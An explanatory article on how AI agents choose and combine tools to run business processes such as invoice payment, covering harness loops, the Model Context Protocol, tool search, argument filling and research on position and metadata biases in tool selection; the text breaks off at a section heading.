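# How AI agents choose tools, combine software and write code to run business processes

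## What does it mean for an agent to choose its own tools?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. Most of the actions are calls to other software, for example to look up a record in a database, send an email, search the web or start a payment. For most of the history of business computing, programmers decided in advance which program would call which, and in what order. With agents, a language model makes some of these decisions while the work is under way.

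Paying a supplier's invoice is a good test case because nearly every company does it and mistakes cost money. Suppose a furniture supplier bills a company €12,000 for 40 chairs at €300 each. Before paying, someone has to match the invoice to the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, and get a manager's approval. Then they pay and record the payment in the accounts. These steps form a business process, a set of coordinated activities that together achieve an organisation's goal. Now suppose the warehouse received only 38 chairs. A clerk might pay €11,400, query the supplier or wait for the other two chairs, depending on company rules and the supplier's answer. An agent that takes over the job has to handle the same discrepancy.

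### The loop and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, calls the model in a loop and executes the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

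So the model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, in the documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. This matters to a business because every action first passes through ordinary software, which can refuse it.

The prompt grows with each round because it includes the earlier calls and their results. It must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text, measured in tokens (short pieces of words), that the model can take into account at once. Tool descriptions also take up room in this window. An order, an invoice and a delivery record fit easily, but ten years of a supplier's account history may not. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn and fill the window, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length.

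### One tool call, from request to result

A tool is a function that the agent may call. Often it is a thin wrapper around an API, which is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. If the company's purchasing system has an API, a developer can wrap part of it as a tool for looking up orders. The model never sees the code behind the tool. It sees the tool metadata: the name of the server that offers the tool, the tool's own name, a description and a parameter schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs that the tool accepts. In the format of Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the order lookup could look like this:

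```json
{
  "name": "get_purchase_order",
  "description": "Return the items, quantities and prices of one purchase order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number as printed on the invoice"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_number"]
  }
}
```

The harness sends this definition to the model together with the task and the text of the invoice. The model finds the order number on the invoice and returns a structured request with the tool's name and one argument, `"order_number": "PO-4417"`. The harness applies any checks the company has installed and runs the query. It then sends the model the whole conversation again with the result, 40 chairs at €300, added at the end. The model will probably request the delivery record next. When that record shows 38 chairs, the model has to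 choose the next step itself, because nobody wrote one down for this invoice.

Tool calls also fail, and the failures affect what the model does next. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a specification for connecting tools to agents, separates two kinds of error. A request for a tool that does not exist is a protocol error, which models seldom recover from. A date in the wrong format is an execution error, and the harness should show the model the error message so that it can correct the date and retry. The steps an agent takes therefore depend partly on how clearly the developers of its tools wrote the error messages.

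### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets applications connect agents to tools offered by separate servers. The application asks a server for its list of tools, receives the metadata and sends back calls in a common format, so a developer can write one server for a purchasing system and use it with many agents. By design, the application keeps the full conversation and handles the user's consent, while each server receives only the information it needs. Anthropic released MCP in late 2024. A year later it donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up together. Under MCP's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, not their employers, and two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say. In December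 2025 the project reported 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026 downloads had reached almost half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The download figures show fast growth but are a poor guide to how many companies use MCP, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. Claude's own directory is far smaller, with just over 950 servers according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

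### Five degrees of choice

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, divides all such systems into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code that a programmer wrote beforehand directs the models and tools. In an agent, the model directs its own process. This distinction is a useful start, but the agent category includes very different systems, which the invoice example can help separate further.

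In a **fixed workflow**, the designer decides the steps, their order and the tool for each step. A language model may still take part, for instance by reading a badly scanned invoice, but its output changes the route only at branches the designer drew. If the designer foresaw short deliveries, the delivery of 38 chairs follows the right branch. If not, the process stops or waits for a person. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) describes this weakness in all systems with predefined decisions.

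When an agent works from a short list of tools, the designer supplies perhaps five: look up an order, look up a delivery, request approval, pay, and record a payment. The agent decides which to call, in what order, with which arguments, and when the job is finished. The designer can still read the whole list and test each tool, but no longer controls the sequence, so approval is not guaranteed to come before payment unless the harness enforces that order separately.

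Suppose the supplier bills in Polish złoty and none of the five tools converts currencies. An agent with access to a large catalogue of tools can search for one that does. The designer now decides which catalogue the agent may search and who may add tools to it, but no longer knows which tools the agent will use for a given invoice. The catalogue's contents can also change while the agent is working, because MCP servers can change their lists of tools at any point.

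**A tool can be another agent.** The haulage company may run an agent that can check whether the two missing chairs are on a lorry. The invoice agent chooses which agent to ask and how to word the task. Its designer decides which outside agents it may contact and what information may leave the company. Neither the invoice agent nor its designer can see which tools the other agent uses or what steps it takes.

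An agent can write **new code** to reconcile invoices that no existing tool can handle, such as those with hundreds of lines and part-deliveries to several warehouses. The designer decides where the program runs, which data and networks it can reach, and whether a person reviews it before it runs, but the code and any mistakes in it come from the agent.

Real systems mix these degrees, sometimes within one task, and the length of a tool list is a bad measure of how much choice a designer has given the agent. Bolin shows part of the list that Codex gives its model. It is short, but it includes a "shell" tool that runs commands on the user's computer, which is enough for the agent to write a program and run it. Codex can confine the shell tool to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, but it does not confine tools from outside MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

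More choice is not always better. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest design that works. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and it warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. By that standard, the reason to use an agent for invoices is to handle the exceptions, since an invoice that matches its order and delivery hardly needs one.

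### Earlier attempts to automate the choice

Computer scientists tried to let software choose its own tools long before language models. Around 2000, companies began to offer web services, functions that other programs could call over the internet through a machine-readable interface. UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration) was a standard for public directories where providers would register their services and customers' software would find them. BPEL (Business Process Execution Language) let a programmer write out a process as a series of service calls for an engine to run, but the programmer still chose every step. OWL-S was designed to let software make those choices. It was a formal vocabulary for stating what a service does, how it works and how to call it, precisely enough for software to pick unfamiliar services and chain them together.

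Chaining services was a planning problem, and *Automatic Web Service Composition* (Diac, 2020) sets out its simplest form. A service is a pair (*I*, *O*) of the inputs it needs and the outputs it returns. A request is a pair of what the user knows and what the user wants. The planner keeps a set *P* of known items, which at first holds only what the user knows. It can add a service to the plan when *P* contains all of that service's inputs (*I* ⊆ *P*), and it then adds the service's outputs to *P*. It stops when *P* contains everything the user wants. For the invoice, *P* starts with the invoice number. One service turns the invoice number into an order number, a second turns the order number into the quantity ordered, and a third turns the order number into the quantity delivered, which completes the plan. Software can find a valid plan quickly, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which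 means that no known method is fast in every case.

In this form the items match only if their names are identical. A service that returns `order_number` cannot feed one that expects `purchase_order_id`. Diac's services also only supply information, so the model doesn't cover the actual payment. Researchers worked on the naming problem. The organisers of an annual competition that ran from 2005 to 2010 began with identical names, added a hierarchy of concepts in 2006 and introduced a formal web vocabulary in 2007. But richer matching required providers to write more about each service.

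That burden is the most likely reason businesses made so little use of the idea. In *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration*, Pesl (2025) grants that the classical planners always produced correct results, but blames their low uptake on formal modelling that was laborious, error-prone and brittle. Diac also found developers reluctant to adopt rigid specifications, and pointed out a circular problem, that automatic composition is only worthwhile once many providers have described their services. Both judgements come from researchers in the field, and neither is based on a survey of companies. A shortage of services was probably not the cause, since *Web services composition* (2014), a survey of the research, cites a count of 28,606 public services from 7,739 providers.

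Some people at the time thought adoption would just take longer. On a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Chiusano (2004) suggested that industry was still busy adopting basic web services. Sycara, a member of the OWL-S coalition, replied in the same discussion that new technologies take time and that even the paper clip took 20 years to perfect. Sixteen years later, Diac still found practical applications "very limited".

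Robotic process automation (RPA) required nothing from service providers. An RPA bot follows a script to operate existing programs through their screens, as a clerk would. Dumas and colleagues say it suits repetitive work in which someone can foresee and script every situation. The bot can copy invoice data into an accounting system, but if 38 chairs arrive instead of 40, it will stop unless someone wrote a rule for short deliveries.

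Language models removed most of the need to write formal descriptions of services. Providers already document their APIs for human programmers, often in a format called OpenAPI that mixes structured fields with ordinary sentences, and a model can read that documentation as it is. It can usually work out that `order_number` and `purchase_order_id` mean the same thing without a formal declaration. But the older approach guaranteed correct combinations, and language models don't. When Pesl had models write programs that combined several services in a car-industry case study, only those with more than 70 billion parameters solved any of the tasks perfectly. Those models dated from 2024 or earlier. Current ones are far stronger, but they still offer no proof that their combinations are correct.

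Pesl also notes that this kind of composition leaves behind a program that an engineer can read, correct and reuse, whereas an agent calls the tools directly as it goes. This lets the agent take account of the last result when it makes each choice. *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition* (2025) reviews a handful of earlier systems, and the only one that covered every phase from the request to monitoring and repair also mixed planning with execution. But an agent that works this way gives the company no finished plan to check before the first call. An OWL-S planner that lacked a description found no plan, whereas an agent that misreads a description may already have paid for 40 chairs before anyone can check its choices.

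## How does an agent find the right tool among thousands?

The simplest way to give an agent its tools is to put every definition in the prompt. Five definitions use few tokens, but the total climbs once a company connects several MCP servers. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five common servers with 58 tools, whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the agent starts work. GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, accounts for 35 of those tools and 26,000 of the tokens. The messaging service Slack has only 11 tools, but they use 21,000 tokens, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their definitions use. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

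The harness resends these definitions with the rest of the prompt at each round. Prompt caching makes this cheaper because the provider stores the model's processing of the start of the prompt and reuses it while that start stays identical. But the definitions still take up space in the context window, and the model still has to choose among them. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page of developer documentation, Claude gets significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 available. The page doesn't give test results or model names for that threshold, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. The most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

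### Searching the catalogue

Tool search replaces the long list with one extra tool that looks things up in a catalogue. In Anthropic's version, the developer still supplies every definition but marks most of them as deferred, which keeps them out of the prompt. The model starts with the search tool and a few others that the developer left loaded, ideally the three to five that it uses most. For the invoice in Polish złoty, the search would go like this:

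1. The model sees that none of its loaded tools converts currencies and calls the search tool with a query such as `currency|exchange`.
2. The search software compares the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of all the tools in the catalogue.
3. It returns references to the three to five best matches.
4. The provider's software expands these references into full definitions and adds them to the conversation.
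5. The model picks one of the tools and calls it in the usual way.

The new definitions go into the conversation after the start of the prompt, so prompt caching keeps working. They stay there, so the agent can use the same tool later without another search. A catalogue can hold up to 10,000 tools, but the search only covers definitions that the developer has supplied.

Anthropic offers two search methods for step 2. One matches a text pattern exactly, so the query above would miss a tool described as "convert foreign money". The other, BM25, ranks tools by the words they share with an ordinary-language query and gives rare words more weight. Developers can also add embedding search, in which a separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then returns the tools whose vectors are closest to the query's.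 This can connect "foreign money" with "exchange rate" even though they share no words.

All three methods depend on what the developer wrote about the tool. Anthropic contrasts a tool called `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists what it can search by and what it returns, with one called `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query". The second may never turn up in a search, even if it works well.

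In Anthropic's example of a setup with more than 50 tools, search cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, search also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. It removed about half of Opus 4's errors and about two fifths of Opus 4.5's, so the proportional reductions were similar. Both models are from 2025, and Anthropic's documentation gives no such figures for newer ones. Each search takes time, so Anthropic suggests loading all the tools when there are fewer than ten.

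### Requests that need several tools

To process the złoty invoice, the agent has to convert the currency, look up the order, look up the delivery and make the payment. Suppose it has to search for a separate tool for each task, and each search succeeds independently with probability 0.9. It would find all four tools about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so it would be missing at least one tool for roughly one invoice in three.

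Some common ways of scoring a search hide this problem. Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, tested embedding search on 140 requests and 121 tools from five MCP servers. When the search returned three tools, 97.1% of requests got at least one relevant tool. But on average it found only 59.6% of the relevant tools, and it took ten results to raise that to 90.6%. (The paper also reports a 99.6% saving in tokens whether the search returns one tool or ten. That is hard to believe for ten, which make up 8% of the catalogue.)

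A stricter measure is completeness at *k*, the share of requests for which the first *k* search results include every tool the request requires. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (October 2026), Zhang first applied this measure to ToolRet, a collection of 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools. More than half of the requests need only one tool, and the five search methods tested put it in their first ten results 58% to 67% of the time. For requests that need four or more tools, they returned the full set only 8% to 17% of the time. The embedding model that did best on single-tool requests lost its lead on requests for two or three tools, so a developer who picks a search method by its overall score may pick the wrong one.

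Zhang then compared several designs on two harder collections. AppWorld is a simulated world of everyday apps with 456 functions, and each of its 345 test requests needs between 2 and 12 of them. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks and 257 tools from 28 real MCP servers. The designs differ mainly in how much work they do before they return a list:

- **Single-shot search** compares the text of the request with each tool once, by keyword or by embedding.
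- **Decomposition** has a language model split the request into parts, then searches for each part.
- **Server-then-tool search** has the model name the kind of server and operation it needs. Software then matches the server first and the tool second.
- **Graph-based search** follows links from one tool to another whose output it needs.
- **Hierarchical search** lets a model browse the catalogue level by level and decide where to look next. Zhang used a system called AnyTool.
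- **Trained set search** learns from past requests which tools belong together. Zhang used a system called COLT.

| Design | Complete sets in first 16 results, AppWorld | Same, MCP-Bench | Model calls per request | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot, keyword | 0% | 12.6% | 0 | Nothing |
| Single-shot, embedding (better of two) | 6.4% | 33.0% | 0 | Nothing |
| Decomposition | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 | Nothing |
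| Server-then-tool | 0% | 24.3% | 1 | Nothing |
| Graph-based | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0 | A graph of the tools |
| Hierarchical (AnyTool) | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 to 38 | Tools grouped by app or server |
| Trained (COLT) | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 | 75 to 90 labelled requests |

Only the last two designs found all the necessary tools for at least a tenth of the AppWorld requests. COLT takes little compute to run, but someone must first collect example requests and label the tools each one needs. A company that has processed thousands of invoices could do this for invoices, but probably not for the unusual jobs it wants an agent for. Training also doesn't guarantee a good result. A second trained method, HYSET, completed almost nothing, although Zhang could run only a simplified version.

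AnyTool needs no examples, but it took about five minutes and 100,000 tokens per request. That is more than the 65,000 tokens needed to list every tool in the AppWorld catalogue once. But the list has to be sent again at every step, so an agent that took 19 steps would receive 1.2 million tokens of definitions, before any discount for caching. Zhang did not test how well an agent performs with the full list.

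The two designs also failed in different ways. On AppWorld, 58% of the tools COLT missed were ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer list would recover many of them. AnyTool usually found the tool the request was about but stopped before finding the tools that supply its inputs. For example, a payment tool may require a supplier's account number, but the request "pay this invoice" contains no hint that the agent will need another tool to look it up.

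Graph-based search should handle this case well because it links tools by their inputs and outputs, much as the planners for web services did. But none of the MCP-Bench tools declares what it returns, so the software could not derive links automatically, and a language model had to guess them. MCP lets developers describe a tool's output but does not require it. Tool search therefore depends partly on providers' descriptions again, a reliance that probably held back OWL-S.

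Requests that needed tools from several servers were even harder. COLT found the complete set of tools for 78% of the MCP-Bench tasks that used one server but only 17% of those that used three. Business processes often involve several systems, such as purchasing, warehouse and accounting software, and each may have its own server.

Zhang tested whether an agent can improvise when the retrieved set lacks tools it needs, giving it COLT's first 16 results for each of 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent completed all 21 tasks where the set included every necessary tool, but only 2 of the other 39. Those 39 tasks may have been harder, but the agent completed 26 of them when given the right tools, so missing tools explain most of the gap.

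This test was harsher than ordinary tool search because the agent could not search again. Ordinarily, an agent that discovers halfway through a payment that it needs an account number can look for another tool, but it has to notice the gap first. AnyTool's failures show that a model can stop too soon even when it controls the search. A stronger model should do better. Zhang ran all the model-led steps with DeepSeek-V3.2. In GatewayBench, a separate benchmark Zhang cites, replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 cut task success by an average of 37.6 points in systems that use hierarchical search, where the agent searches in layers, and by 11.9 points in systems that list every tool. The low scores for hierarchical search may therefore be out of date for the best current models. The single-shot scores don't depend on a language model, but larger embedding models than the fairly small ones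 Zhang used would probably raise them.

### Listing and caching under MCP

The client (the part of the application that talks to MCP servers) has to fetch the tool definitions before anyone can search them, so it sends each server a `tools/list` request. A long list arrives in pages, each with a marker that the client uses to request the next. The list may depend on the requester's permissions, so a server could leave the payment tool out of a junior clerk's list. Two servers may also offer tools with the same name, such as `search`. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients add a prefix to tell them apart, but warns against using the server's own name, which may not be unique either.

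The July 2026 specification changed how clients keep the list up to date. Previously, they relied on servers to notify them of changes, which required a connection that stayed open. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the change, reports that many clients and servers had trouble supporting such connections. Servers now attach an estimate, in milliseconds, of how long the list will stay fresh. With a value of 300,000, the client can reuse its copy for five minutes before fetching the list again. Servers can still send notifications, and one that arrives before the estimated time is up overrides the estimate. Servers should also return unchanged lists in the same order, because a reshuffled list would change the start of the prompt and prevent reuse of the cached prompt.

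A server can withdraw or change its currency converter after two minutes, because the five-minute figure is only an estimate. A client that relies on its copy of the list will then keep offering the model the old definition. If a call fails unexpectedly, the client may fetch the list early, but if a changed description causes no error, the client might not notice it until the five minutes are up.

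Servers must also label each list as public or private. A public list can go into a shared cache that serves every user, while a private one must stay with callers who have the same authorisation. If a server mistakenly labels the finance director's list public, a clerk's agent might see the payment tool. That alone should not let the clerk pay anyone, because Model Context Protocol's *Caching* requires servers to apply access controls separately. By default, the official software kit for Python labels lists private and gives them a freshness of zero, as Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains.

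### What registries add

A client can only ask for tools from servers it knows about, and registries help people and software find those servers. The official registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) launched as a preview in September 2025, has an entry for each public server with its name, description, location and instructions for running it, but doesn't store the code. To publish under a name, a developer must prove control of the matching GitHub account or web domain. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but doesn't show whether the server is good or safe. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and the marketplaces that build on its data. Maintainers can remove spam and malicious servers by hand.

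Applications are meant to use marketplaces or other registries that copy the official registry's entries and add their own selection, ratings or checks, instead of reading the official registry directly. Anthropic runs one. The official registry also excludes private servers, so the furniture buyer's purchasing system would belong in a registry the company hosts itself.

Even with a well-run registry, an agent still has to work out which server suits a job. In *From Language to Action*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a recommender to do this, using 5,642 servers and 4,800 software development tasks. They point out that a server can match a task's description perfectly and still be unusable because it needs a different programming language or operating environment. Their system therefore checks these requirements as well as the meaning of the text, and it ranked servers better than the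 methods they compared it with.

### Filling in the arguments

After finding the payment tool, the agent has to fill in the amount, currency, date and supplier's identifier, and the parameter schema often allows mistakes. If `amount` must be a whole number, 11400 is valid but could mean €11,400 or, in a system that counts in cents, €114. Anthropic offers a strict mode that forces the model's requests to match the schema, but it can't determine whether the developer meant euros or cents.

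Example calls show an agent how to fill in a tool's arguments. A developer adds one to five sample sets of arguments to the tool's definition, preferably with realistic values and a mix of simple and complicated cases. The samples show how to format dates and identifiers and which optional fields go together. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. The examples use extra tokens and, according to Anthropic's documentation, do not work with its tool search, although the company introduced the two features as complementary. A developer who needs tool search for a large catalogue therefore has to put the same information into the tool descriptions.

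Some tool arguments come from the results of earlier calls. Since July 2026, MCP has had no sessions of its own, so a server that has to link calls returns an identifier, which the model must copy into later requests. For example, a payment system might return a batch number when the agent starts a batch and require it with each payment. The protocol's maintainers consider it an advantage that the model can see the number and pass it from tool to tool, but the model can also copy the wrong number.

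*MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the choice of tools and arguments together. The researchers gave 11 models 178 tasks, each with a list of 20 tools that included the correct ones and distractors, some unrelated and some easy to confuse with the correct tools. To pass, a model had to make exactly the expected calls, with the right arguments wherever only one set was correct. The models averaged 91% on everyday tasks that needed one tool, 50% on multi-step everyday tasks and 35% on multi-step professional tasks. The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 71.6%.

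These are 2025 models, and the scoring failed an agent for even one harmless extra lookup. Still, the right tools were on the list every time, so better search could not have prevented these failures. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the list for three of the models and found that more distractors lowered scores only slightly, while the number of steps mattered far more. They also edited the tasks by hand so that each had a single correct solution. Real catalogues seldom guarantee this, because a company may well have three currency converters that would all do the job.

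## Why does it pick one tool over another that does the same job?

Suppose the company's catalogue holds three currency converters that could handle the invoice in złoty. The first charges two cents a call, the second is free but often fails, and the third uses yesterday's exchange rates. A clerk who had worked with all three would know this, but the model has only the tот metadata, plus any record of past failures that someone puts in the prompt. Price, speed and reliability can therefore affect its choice only if the metadata or prompt mentions them, or if the model learned something about the provider in training.

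Strong models usually avoid a tool when its metadata discloses a weakness. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted flawed copies of working tools next to the originals and gave eight models 120 tasks. The descriptions of some copies revealed that they returned old data or were out of date. The six commercial models called those copies in only 1% to 2% of the tasks where they appeared. This is good for the user, but it gives the owner of the third converter a reason not to disclose that it uses yesterday's rates.

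### Changing one field at a time

Real tools tend to differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference decided an agent's choice. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) avoided this problem by building sets of tools that differed in a single field. They started from the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools and found that tools for the same job often share a name and a similar description but take different inputs. For example, 169 tools named `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters.

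The researchers chose five tasks, which were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, filing an issue on GitHub (such as a bug report) and opening a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code). They wrote two versions of each of the four metadata fields. Server names, tool names and schemas each had a common form and a rarer one from the real catalogue, while descriptions had a one-line version and a longer one that also explained the parameters.

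The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Each model received 50 requests per task with two, three or five candidate tools. They rotated the list of tools so that each one appeared equally often in every position. They recorded only which tool the model called, and no tool ran.

To separate the effect of the metadata from the effect of position, Li and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice among options. It gives the probability that the language model picks the tool in position *i*:

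Pr(*i*) = exp(*βx*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*βx*ⱼ + *γ*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the tool has the common (or fuller) version of the field and 0 if it has the other. *β* is the advantage of that version, and *γ*ᵢ is the advantage of position *i* over the last position. The exponential turns each tool's score into a positive weight, and the tool's probability of being chosen is its share of the total weight.

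In an example with two converters, being in first position adds *γ* = 1 to a converter's score and having the common schema adds *β* = 2. If only the second converter has the common schema, the first has a weight of *e*¹ ≈ 2.7 and the second *e*² ≈ 7.4, so the model picks the second 73% of the time. If both have the same schema, it picks the first 73% of the time.

Changes to the parameter schema had the largest and most consistent effects. Among effects statistically distinguishable from zero, the median size in log-odds was 3.82 for schemas and 1.48 for server names, or odds of about 46 to 1 and 4 to 1 between two tools in equivalent positions. Descriptions that explained the parameters had a clear effect in 21 of 30 comparisons, always in favour of the tool that had them. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29.

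The models preferred schemas that list each input separately. When filing an issue, they chose a tool with separate fields for `owner`, `repo`, `title` and `body` over one with a single `params_dict` in 93% to 100% of trials. That is hardly a bias, since the second schema didn't specify what to put in the dictionary, and a careful programmer would avoid it too. The order task is a fairer test because both versions listed the same three inputs, but one wrapped them in an outer object. Four of the five models still preferred the unwrapped version, and DeepSeek showed no clear preference.

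The name of a single field could also change which tool a model picked. In the email task with two tools, renaming one tool's `to` field as `recipient_id` cut that tool's share to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model, while renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The name `recipient_id` probably did worse because it suggests an internal identifier, and the request contained an email address. When Li and colleagues gave the fields of both tools the same written descriptions, the drop nearly disappeared. Similarly, if an invoice shows a bank account number and neither of two payment tools explains its fields, a model might choose the tool with an `iban` field over the one with a `payee_id` field.

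The wording of the request also affected which tool the models chose. They more often chose tools with separate `owner` and `repo` fields when the request gave the two names separately. When it gave them as one path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`, this preference weakened in all five models and reversed in Qwen. This is good evidence that models compare the schema with the request when choosing a tool, not only when filling in its arguments.

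### The pull of first position

A model tends to pick the first tool in the list when the metadata gives it little basis for choosing. In the order task with two tools that differed only in their server name or tool name, all five models picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of promotional wording in tool listings, also found that order mattered most when the listings gave the agent no basis for choosing. In an earlier study, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools, and it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

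Models also favour options near the front of long lists, as *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found in general selection tasks with up to 160 options. The researchers saw similar trends when they reversed the numbering, so the cause seems to be the order itself rather than a preference for low numbers.

Position matters less when tools differ in substance. Li and colleagues ran another email test in which the two tools differed in all four fields, as real tools often do. In the four models with precise estimates, the schema had a larger effect than position.

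A requirement in the task can completely override the effect of a tool's position. Li and colleagues offered five models two email tools that were identical except that one had an optional `cc` field for copying in another person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked whichever tool came first in 81% to 100% of trials. When the request did mention one, all five models picked the tool with the `cc` field in every valid trial, even when that tool came second.

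But a bad parameter name could lead agents to choose the wrong tool. When the tool with the `cc` field also used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53% to 67% of the trials that required a copy. In the rest, they picked the tool that couldn't copy anyone in. This is the most worrying result in the study for a business, because the agent's preference makes it fail the task.

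The same converter may come first on every invoice because randomising the tool order, the obvious remedy, conflicts with prompt caching. If the agent uses tool search, the harness could shuffle the search results instead, with little downside.

### How uneven are choices among real tools?

Li and colleagues built their tools for the experiment. In *BiasBusters* (2025), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues instead measured choices among APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They formed ten groups of five APIs that do the same job, such as translation or weather forecasting. For each group, they wrote 100 requests that any of the five APIs could answer. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every API came first once.

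Their measure of bias is the total variation distance from an even split. If *K* tools can do the job and tool *i* receives a share *P*ᵢ of the calls, then

*δ* = ½ Σᵢ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

Suppose five converters receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% of the calls. An even share would be 20%, so the differences are 40, 0, 10, 10 and 20 percentage points. They add up to 80, and half of that gives *δ* = 0.40. This means 40% of the calls would have to move to another converter to make the shares equal. The formula halves the sum because each call that moves lowers one converter's share and raises another's. With five tools, the maximum *δ* is 0.8, when one tool gets every call.

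The researchers calculated the same score for positions in the list. An agent that always picked the first tool would score 0.8 for position and 0 for APIs, because the rotation puts each API first equally often. An agent that always picked the same API would score 0 for position and 0.8 for APIs.

Averaged over the groups, the seven models' scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for preference among APIs and from 0.17 to 0.50 for preference by position. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the weakest preference among APIs and the strongest for early positions, which fits the idea that models choose by order when no tool stands out. Most of the models also favoured the same APIs, so a provider that one model rarely picks can't count on the others to make up for it.

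These models, which include GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Larger versions of Qwen3 were less biased than smaller ones, so the scores may overstate the bias of current models. The 2026 results from Li and colleagues show that the bias persists, although they come mostly from mid-range models with extended reasoning off or set to a minimum.

Blankenstein and colleagues then looked for causes. The best predictor of an API's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, but even that was weak. A linear model that combined it with other features, such as the description's length and the API's age, explained less than 40% of the variation. The researchers also replaced parts of the metadata with random text. Scrambling descriptions changed the choices more than scrambling names did. Scrambling nearly everything made the choices less even, so the models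 must have been relying on cues that nobody has identified.

Exposure in training is one possible cause, and the researchers tested it directly. They took Qwen3-8B, a small model, and continued its training on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification API. That API's share of the calls rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and reached 12.8% by the end. The relative increase is enormous, but the API still had less than the 20% that an even split would give it. Familiarity can lift a neglected tool, then, but it doesn't explain why a favourite dominates. (Models also have preferences among software libraries and cloud providers when they write code.)

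A model normally decides which tools can do the job and which of those to use together. One proposed remedy separates the two decisions. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first filters the list down to suitable tools, and ordinary software then picks one at random. On a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the tools that passed the filter were suitable, and the filter kept 88.6% of all the suitable ones. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's score for API bias fell from 0.34 to 0.11 and its score for position bias fell from 0.42 to 0.08. The method requires an extra model call for each choice.

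### Why the two studies rank the causes differently

Li and colleagues found that the parameter schema matters most, while Blankenstein and colleagues found that descriptions matter most and parameters least. Both findings can be right because the two groups changed different things.

Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the written explanations of the parameters, while Li and colleagues found their large effects by changing the names and structure of the parameters themselves. The experiments on tool descriptions differed just as much. Blankenstein and colleagues replaced a description with random characters, which removes the main statement of what the tool does, so a large effect is unsurprising. Li and colleagues compared a short but adequate description with a fuller one, both of which included the tool's purpose.

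The size of an effect also depends on which alternative the researchers pick. If Li and colleagues had used `receiver` as their rarer name instead of `recipient_id`, the schema effect in the email task would probably have been small. Also, in most of their comparisons the tools differed in only one field, so the model had no other basis for choosing between them. That can't fully explain the schema effect, though, because it was still the largest in four of the five models when all four fields varied together.

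It is therefore probably a mistake to look for a general ranking of the fields. In both studies, the models seem to check whether a tool fits the request, using whichever field carries that information. To settle this, an experiment would need to make comparable changes to every field of real tools and test them all on the same current models.

### Poor descriptions

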